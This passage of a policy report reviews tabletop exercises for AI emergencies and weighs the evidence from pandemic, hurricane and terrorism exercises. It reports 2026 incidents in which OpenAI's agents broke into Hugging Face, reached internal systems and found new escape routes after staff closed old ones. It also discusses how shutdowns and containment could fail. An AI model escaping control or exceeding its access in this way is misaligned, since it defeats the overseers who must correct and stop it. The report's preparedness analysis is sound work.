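| Two Moonshots, six | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme | An American company claims AGI and wants support | Racing China or reaching an understanding with it |
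| Viral Uplift, ten | A virus created with AI gets out, while others seek similar weapons | The published summary does not separate the two turns | Restricting models or pursuing people who misuse them |
| European exercises, three | Criminals exploit a model that the government has backed | An open-weight model with similar abilities appears | When to call it a crisis, and how widely to share intelligence |

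### The first federal exercises with AI companies

CISA held the first federal AI exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024 (WaterISAC, *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, 2024), a year before RAND's simulated robot attack on Los Angeles. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They included staff from the FBI, the NSA, the Defense and Justice Departments, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Participants practised sharing information and working together across their organisations in response to a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

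The exercise was meant to build working relationships as well as to test them, and a CISA official told CyberScoop that it would lay the groundwork for collaboration between the government and the companies. CISA's press release quoted ten company executives, all of them positive, but did not describe anything that went wrong. A list of the moments when players didn't know whom to call would have been far more useful to other planners.

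Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. This time the players included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems. CISA used the session to test a draft of its AI playbook. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably larger.

These exercises have the clearest published result of any described here. CISA says they helped refine the playbook, published in January 2025. But it has not explained which parts changed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises uncovered a serious fault or only improved the wording.

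CISA has since posted the first scenario online as a resource. That makes it easier for others to hold an exercise, but if many organisers use the same scenario, any similarity in their findings will be partly due to the scenario. The June 2024 scenario came two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies that took part got useful practice in dealing with an incident in an AI-enabled system, but stopping an agent that keeps finding new routes out of its developer's network requires different decisions.

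### A conference, a call centre and a full day in Canada

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation during a conference in Washington. The players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weak infrastructure, and later faced the possibility that China had developed AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign governments, including China's, so the exercise could show a clash between governments. However, people attending a Washington conference may not behave as the Chinese government would.

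The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players struggled to check the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and stay within legal limits. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. He overstated slightly, because CISA's playbook had been out for three months and the national plan for cyber incidents was much older. But he was right about the main part of the scenario, since neither document was written for an AI system getting out of control inside a laboratory.

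Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every possible threat. He is probably right, so a default page for unidentified problems is worth having. The institute's later research on loss of control drew on what it learned from the simulation. Tkeshelashvili, who helped run the simulation, published the seven warning signs with two colleagues the following year.

On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, organised an exercise for emergency call handlers with Fairfax County, Virginia, at the county's public safety operations centre. According to the group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the players discussed how AI could delay emergency services, shut them down for long periods or undermine public trust in them. The scenarios used existing AI tools, and the players looked six to 12 months ahead.

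The group's director called the discussions a wake-up call and warned that the threat was growing faster than the government's preparations. The group exists to reduce catastrophic AI risks, so it presumably believed this beforehand. Its published account includes no specific failures that would help readers judge the claim. The choice of players was still good, because if AI-generated calls flooded the emergency lines, call handlers would have to deal with them hours before a minister heard about it.

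Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in spring 2025. Participants came from government, universities and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. A full day allows much more discussion than RAND's two hours, but it is harder to repeat because few senior officials can spare the time more than once.

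### Lawmakers and ministers in 2026

Members of the US House of Representatives practised responding to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the exercise on 22 July, the day after OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Involving lawmakers makes sense because they would have to debate any new emergency power. But the scenario was a conflict between states, so it provides little evidence about an AI system that no government controls.

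*UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that Britain's Government Office for Science produced five AI scenarios that departments can use to test their policies. The scenarios are more material for an exercise than an exercise. A policy might look sensible in all five and still fail in an emergency because nobody knows who can switch off a model.

Three months later, in October, the British AI minister told Parliament that the government would create a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government could test this capability directly. He also argued that the government could not rely only on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. Officials had found something similar in the European exercises.

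The exercises may have influenced this decision, since a British government body helped design them. But the summer's break-ins, some of which happened during that body's own tests, are at least as likely an explanation. Governments keep some exercises secret, so the published ones probably don't cover everything officials have practised.

### What companies are rehearsing

AI companies also hold exercises, but much of what is publicly known about these exercises concerns politics. Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

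The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly after such an event and would find it difficult. A slowdown could hurt the economy, and anyone can already download many open-weight models. The companies responded mainly by educating members of Congress. Executives didn't expect regulation to pass before a catastrophe, but they wanted to influence the laws that policymakers would turn to afterwards.

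In an exercise that rehearses an incident, engineers practise stopping a model, saving the logs and warning the victims, while in one that rehearses the political reaction, executives practise answering journalists and decide which bill they could accept. A company could be excellent at handling the political reaction and still need ten days to find the last running version of a model, which is how long OpenAI took in July.

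OpenAI told Axios that its teams use "preparedness exercises" to work through a range of possible situations, which they do not treat as inevitable. The exercises may well include technical emergencies, but the company gave no examples or results. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether either company has practised phoning a government duty officer at night.

A company's political planning can also help the public. A company that has thought about a forced shutdown may know which hospitals would need a warning first. But a company preparing to defend itself also has a reason to control what others learn in the first few days, when officials most need the facts. When a government invites a company to an exercise, it should therefore ask for the engineer who can stop the model and not accept a lobbyist instead.

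### Findings that recur

A finding shared by several exercises is more convincing if different people designed them. The designers of these exercises overlap considerably. Gregory Smith co-wrote all three American RAND reports, and the European exercises used the same two-turn method. Many players in the American exercises were also similar, since they already worked on AI or national security. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency research partly with gifts from donors who also support work on AI risks, although it states that donors have no influence on its findings.

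An exercise's format can also hide a problem. RAND's players start in the same room with someone already chairing the meeting, so the exercise cannot test whether anyone knows who should call it. This may explain why unclear authority, which worries many people who write about AI emergencies, is less prominent in the results than slow attribution.

Real incidents are a useful check because nobody designed them as an exercise. The table includes them where they support a finding.

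| Finding | Where it appeared | How independent the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Slow attribution delays or distorts the response | All four Robot Insurgency sessions, and the Institute for Security and Technology simulation to some extent | Both scenarios made the cause uncertain on purpose. The Hugging Face breach is independent support, because OpenAI connected its models to it about nine days after they got in |
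| Plans and playbooks are missing | All four Robot Insurgency sessions, the European exercises, and one participant in the Institute for Security and Technology simulation | RAND asked its players what playbooks they needed. The lack of a complete public plan supports the finding |
| Governments depend on companies for technical facts | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises | All three used RAND's method, but the players came from four countries. The incidents of 2026 support it strongly |
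| Authority to act is unclear | The Institute for Security and Technology simulation, in general terms | One exercise with few published details. RAND's format makes the problem hard to see |
| There is no agreed threshold for a national crisis | The European exercises | One set of exercises in three countries. RAND had reported the same gap in 2025, so the scenario's writers may have expected it |
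| Governments need a way to cooperate with rivals | All four Robot Insurgency sessions, and some players in Two Moonshots | The writers overlap, and other Two Moonshots players preferred to compete with China |
| An intruder may have compromised normal communications | One Robot Insurgency session | One group only, though OpenAI's agents did get into the company's internal systems |
| Disease surveillance is the most urgent need | Viral Uplift | One scenario, which begins after the virus has escaped |
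| Specific warnings help more than broad ones | The European exercises | One set of exercises, and the players did not send any real warnings |

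## Does a successful exercise show that a plan will work?

No government has yet held an exercise for an AI emergency and then faced a large AI emergency. The best evidence on whether exercises predict how well a plan will work comes from pandemics, hurricanes and terrorist attacks, which have sometimes followed an exercise within months or years.

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Most worked from their usual offices by phone and email, and ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, describes a scenario in which the pandemic affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

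The report concluded that Britain's command arrangements were sound but that its plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to organisations that no longer existed.

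COVID-19 arrived a little over three years later. By then, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on excess deaths, but not the plans for expanding health and social care or the review of the 2011 strategy. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The board responsible for them did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government was moving staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

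Yet in October 2020 the government told Parliament that it had accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations, as the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2020) shows. Both statements can be true, because a department can act on a recommendation for years without completing it, so a progress report is useful only if it counts the completed recommendations.

Cygnus also gave players no practice at stopping a virus early, the problem that mattered most in early 2020, because its scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic. The Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Players in Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, did discuss quarantine during an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and asked for a quarantine plan and a briefing on South Korea's experience. The health department made nobody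 responsible for the exercise's 12 actions and never completed either of those two.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States had a similar warning but much less time to act on it. From January to August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists two tabletops, a federal seminar and a four-day functional exercise that ended on 16 August. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

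HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) recorded some successes, such as conference calls that helped federal agencies coordinate their public messages despite early technical trouble. But the New York Times, which obtained the draft, reported in March 2020 that agencies had also competed over who was in charge, and that states and hospitals had struggled to find out what equipment was available. Both problems returned during the real pandemic.

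The administration did little about many of these lessons, according to HuffPost, which cites the Times. The White House pointed to a September 2019 order to improve flu vaccines, but that didn't help against a coronavirus. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Cygnus because it comes from press reports, not an inquiry that checked each lesson. The administration also couldn't have built new mask factories in five months, though it had time to decide which agency would lead.

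### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and volunteer groups met for eight days to plan for an imaginary hurricane, Pam, that would flood New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's report, shows that the planners had foreseen most of what happened, including failing hospital generators and hundreds of thousands of displaced people. They had also expected 67,000 deaths, about 40 times the actual number.

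The planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write a plan instead of testing one. The draft was still unfinished when Katrina hit, but it helped. Rescue crews used a method from the workshops to move thousands of people to high ground, and some of those people went on to medical staging areas that the planners had proposed.

Many others waited on dry ground for days without food, water or transport. At a workshop in late July 2005, the planners had called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers 50 hours before a storm, but considered the transport planning less than 10% complete. No level of government arranged the buses, and the contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina came ashore. The planners had also lost time in September 2004, when FEMA postponed a follow-up session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million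 it eventually committed to the project.

In all three cases, the faults that players found were real, and officials corrected only some of them in time. A failed exercise is good evidence against a plan, because a fault that appears when players are rested and safe will probably appear in an emergency too. A successful exercise is much weaker evidence for a plan, because conditions in an emergency are harder. But these three cases probably make exercises look less useful than they are. Inquiries study disasters in which the response went badly, and an exercise that led officials to fix a fault quietly would leave little trace.

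### Do exercises make people perform better?

The health service's response to the Manchester Arena bombing is a more encouraging case. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health staff had held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a more realistic one called Socrates, in which ambulance crews and hospitals dealt with 187 simulated casualties in real time. Both exercises used a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals, and the health service followed that plan on the night of the bombing.

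*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. The other 17 comparisons of how the response had gone showed no clear difference. The two groups rated their performance about equally, and about nine in ten people in each said their main role had been clear.

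The interviews are more persuasive. One responder kept operating theatre space free for head injuries after learning to do so in the Socrates exercise. Another said that the health service would not have used the new plan without the confidence it gained from that exercise. The survey may also have understated the benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended. Skryabina and colleagues are too generous in calling their evidence strong and objective, since they relied on what volunteers said about themselves and did not measure whether patients did better.

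The police did less well that night. According to the public inquiry into the bombing, a 2016 exercise had already shown that the force's duty officer would have too much to do, and the duty officer was overloaded again in the real attack. A plan for AI emergencies that gives one duty officer most of the early calls could fail in the same way.

Reviews of many exercises show gains in knowledge and practised skills, but contain little evidence from real emergencies. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies of full-scale exercises, all of them observational. Fifteen measured what people or organisations had learned, and seven asked participants for their reactions. Only one looked at how responders behaved and whether patients survived in a real event, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise.

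Studies of disaster training in general are better designed. *Preparing medical first responders for crises* (Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 55 of them. Twenty had a separate comparison group, and 14 of those assigned people to groups at random. The other 35 compared the same people before and after training. Most studies used knowledge tests or participants' own ratings, but some measured performance directly, such as how accurately people sorted simulated casualties by urgency.

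*Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom’s taxonomy*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies with comparison groups, found a large average gain from training. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trained participant would score higher than about 87% of the comparison group. Practical skills improved the most. But only three of the programmes used tabletop exercises, and 14 of the studies were of students. None of this research is about ministers deciding whether to stop an AI company's work.

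It is also unclear how long the gains last. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* examines exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Countries that had practised together said this had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but players rated the exercises lowest for identifying important gaps, which is a planner's main reason to hold one.

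### Four reasons for distrust

Players know that an exercise is a game. A minister can order a company to stop its main product without costing anyone money, so the decision reveals little about what she would do with the company's chief executive on the phone and the markets falling. Players also know the date in advance. In the months before Cygnus, many local groups held workshops to prepare, and some organisations wrote new plans. The exercise therefore tested them when they were close to their best. They still fell short, which was informative, but a good result would have been hard to interpret.

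No-notice drills solve part of this problem. If the duty officer isn't expecting a call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the drill tests the contact list in its normal state. The English health service requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, and a similar rule would suit AI developers. But a decision made in a drill never has consequences as serious as it would in a real emergency.

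Designers may also choose a problem that players can solve. The organisers of the Hurricane Pam exercise dropped pre-storm evacuation and five other topics to save money. Other plans already covered evacuation, and every exercise has to leave something out. However, the agency that pays for an exercise often also owns the plan being tested, and a bad result would embarrass it. In an AI exercise, the convenient assumption would be that the developer's off switch always works.

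The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that outside experts challenge the design of each exercise, asking the "what if" questions that officials had neglected. Outside evaluators could also judge the results. Outside review would work best if the reviewers could add one inject that the organisers had not approved. It would achieve much less if the agency picked only reviewers it trusted, or if secrecy kept them from seeing the weakest parts of the plan.

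A government can also run honest exercises and then ignore the findings. The Inquiry found that the same weaknesses recurred in exercises from 2003 to 2016, and that the reports had become "an end in themselves". Secrecy made this easier. England's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only because another body took legal action in 2020. The association's chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. HHS released its final report on Crimson Contagion in September 2020, four months after a freedom of information request.

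Publishing the corrective actions lets outsiders check them. The Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. These deadlines can easily become unclear when an exercise has several phases, as Britain's latest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, does. Live play in its first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), but the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promised the full report only for winter 2026. The government could argue that the three months had not yet begun, because a fourth phase planned for the summer of 2026 was part of the same exercise. It did use early findings in the new strategy, which replaced the 2011 one.

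Publication still doesn't show that a correction works, so agencies also need retests. As with the contact drill, one retest is not enough. A plan that would fail 30% of the time passes one exercise 70% of the time, but passes ten in a row only about 3% of the time. Few governments will hold ten large exercises on the same plan, but ten drills would be easy to hold.

In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations often write "fantasy documents" for dangers they have little experience of, such as nuclear war or a giant oil spill. These are detailed plans for things that nobody knows how to do. They mainly persuade the public, and sometimes the planners, that experts have the danger under control, which makes it easier to continue the risky activity. An exercise can make such a plan more convincing without making it more likely to work.

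Something like this happened after Cygnus. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that he had been "reassured that essentially everything was in hand" because there was a structure to follow up the exercise, but the board at the centre of that structure stopped meeting for a year while he was in office.

AI fits Clarke's description well. Nobody has experience recovering from a large loss of control over AI, but companies and governments benefit from appearing able to do it. A developer might cite a successful exercise as a reason to release a model it doesn't know how to contain.

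Clarke's objection is much weaker for the ordinary parts of a plan, because an exercise can show whether a phone number works. The draft plan from the Hurricane Pam exercise also helped rescuers, even though everyone knew it was unfinished. Officials can limit false reassurance by deciding beforehand what would count as a failure and listing the untested parts on the plan's first page. If no possible result would have changed the plan or delayed a release, the exercise served only to reassure people.

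### Why success proves less for AI

Unlike a flu virus, an AI agent might be able to read the government's plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found new routes after staff had closed the old ones, so a countermeasure that works in an exercise could fail a few days into a real incident. Human attackers also adapt, and exercises can include a team that plays them. For AI, the team could use a real agent on an isolated test network. Publishing the results of an AI exercise is riskier than publishing those of a pandemic exercise, because a detailed list of faults could end up in the next model's training data. An agency could publish how many faults it has found and fixed, and show the details only to outside reviewers.

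The abilities of the AI system in a future emergency are also unknown, so the referee has to assume them, and the result may depend on that assumption. An exercise could instead repeat the same decision with a slow agent and a fast one to find the point at which the plan fails. For example, officials might learn that they can contain an agent that needs an hour to find a new route, but not one that needs ten minutes. This is more useful than knowing only that the exercise succeeded, and it helps officials decide when to test again. The three-year interval that the Inquiry recommends for national pandemic exercises would be too long for AI, because new models could pass the failure point well before the next exercise.

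Finally, there has been no large AI emergency to compare an exercise with. Even in public health, which has many real emergencies to study, *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) found little research on how exercise data support conclusions about real preparedness.

AI planners could use the small incidents of 2026 in a similar way. For example, they could disguise the alarm that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June, mix it with false alarms, and see which teams stop the test. They could then check whether the teams that did well also handled later near-misses better. This would take years, and the answer might not apply to a much larger emergency.

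### Which parts can officials test?

An exercise is the right test for some parts of a plan and useless for others. The table sorts the main parts by what we judge to be the strongest test available before an emergency.

| Part of the plan | Best available test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list | No-notice drill | Whether the phones work during an attack |
| Roles and deputies | Tabletop, then a functional exercise | Whether senior people keep to their roles under pressure |
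| Time needed for a decision | Functional exercise in real time | How much fear and real costs would slow it down |
| Blocking traffic from the weight servers | Technical test on the developer's own systems | Whether there is a route nobody knows about |
| Detecting a misbehaving agent | Technical test with simulated attacks | Attacks unlike the simulated ones |
| Shutting down every copy of a model | Technical test with hidden copies | Copies outside the developer's systems |
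| Running water pumps without the network | Technical test by the water company | How long staff could keep it up |
| A company's willingness to stop its main product | None before a real event | Nearly everything |
| The reaction of the public and rival governments | None before a real event, though surveys and talks give hints | Whether they believe the warning |
| Containing an AI system more capable than any tested so far | None before a real event | Whether any of the measures would work |

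Officials are most likely to confuse an exercise with a technical test when the plan includes a shutdown. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed that OpenAI needed ten days to find its last running version. In a technical test, an independent team could start 20 harmless copies in different parts of the company's systems and give the engineers a day to find them all. If they found only 19, the shutdown would have failed, because the remaining copy might be enough to continue an attack.

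Planners should also treat the decision times from an exercise as minimums, because players already sitting in a room will usually decide faster than officials who have to be woken up. If the plan allows 10 minutes for a decision and players in a functional exercise take 12, the plan needs changing. Even a time of nine minutes probably leaves too small a margin.

Planners need an independent backup for any part of the plan that can't be tested beforehand, such as calling the cloud provider if a company won't stop its model. There may be no backup for containing a far more capable AI system. If there isn't, a successful exercise is no reason to assume that containment would work.
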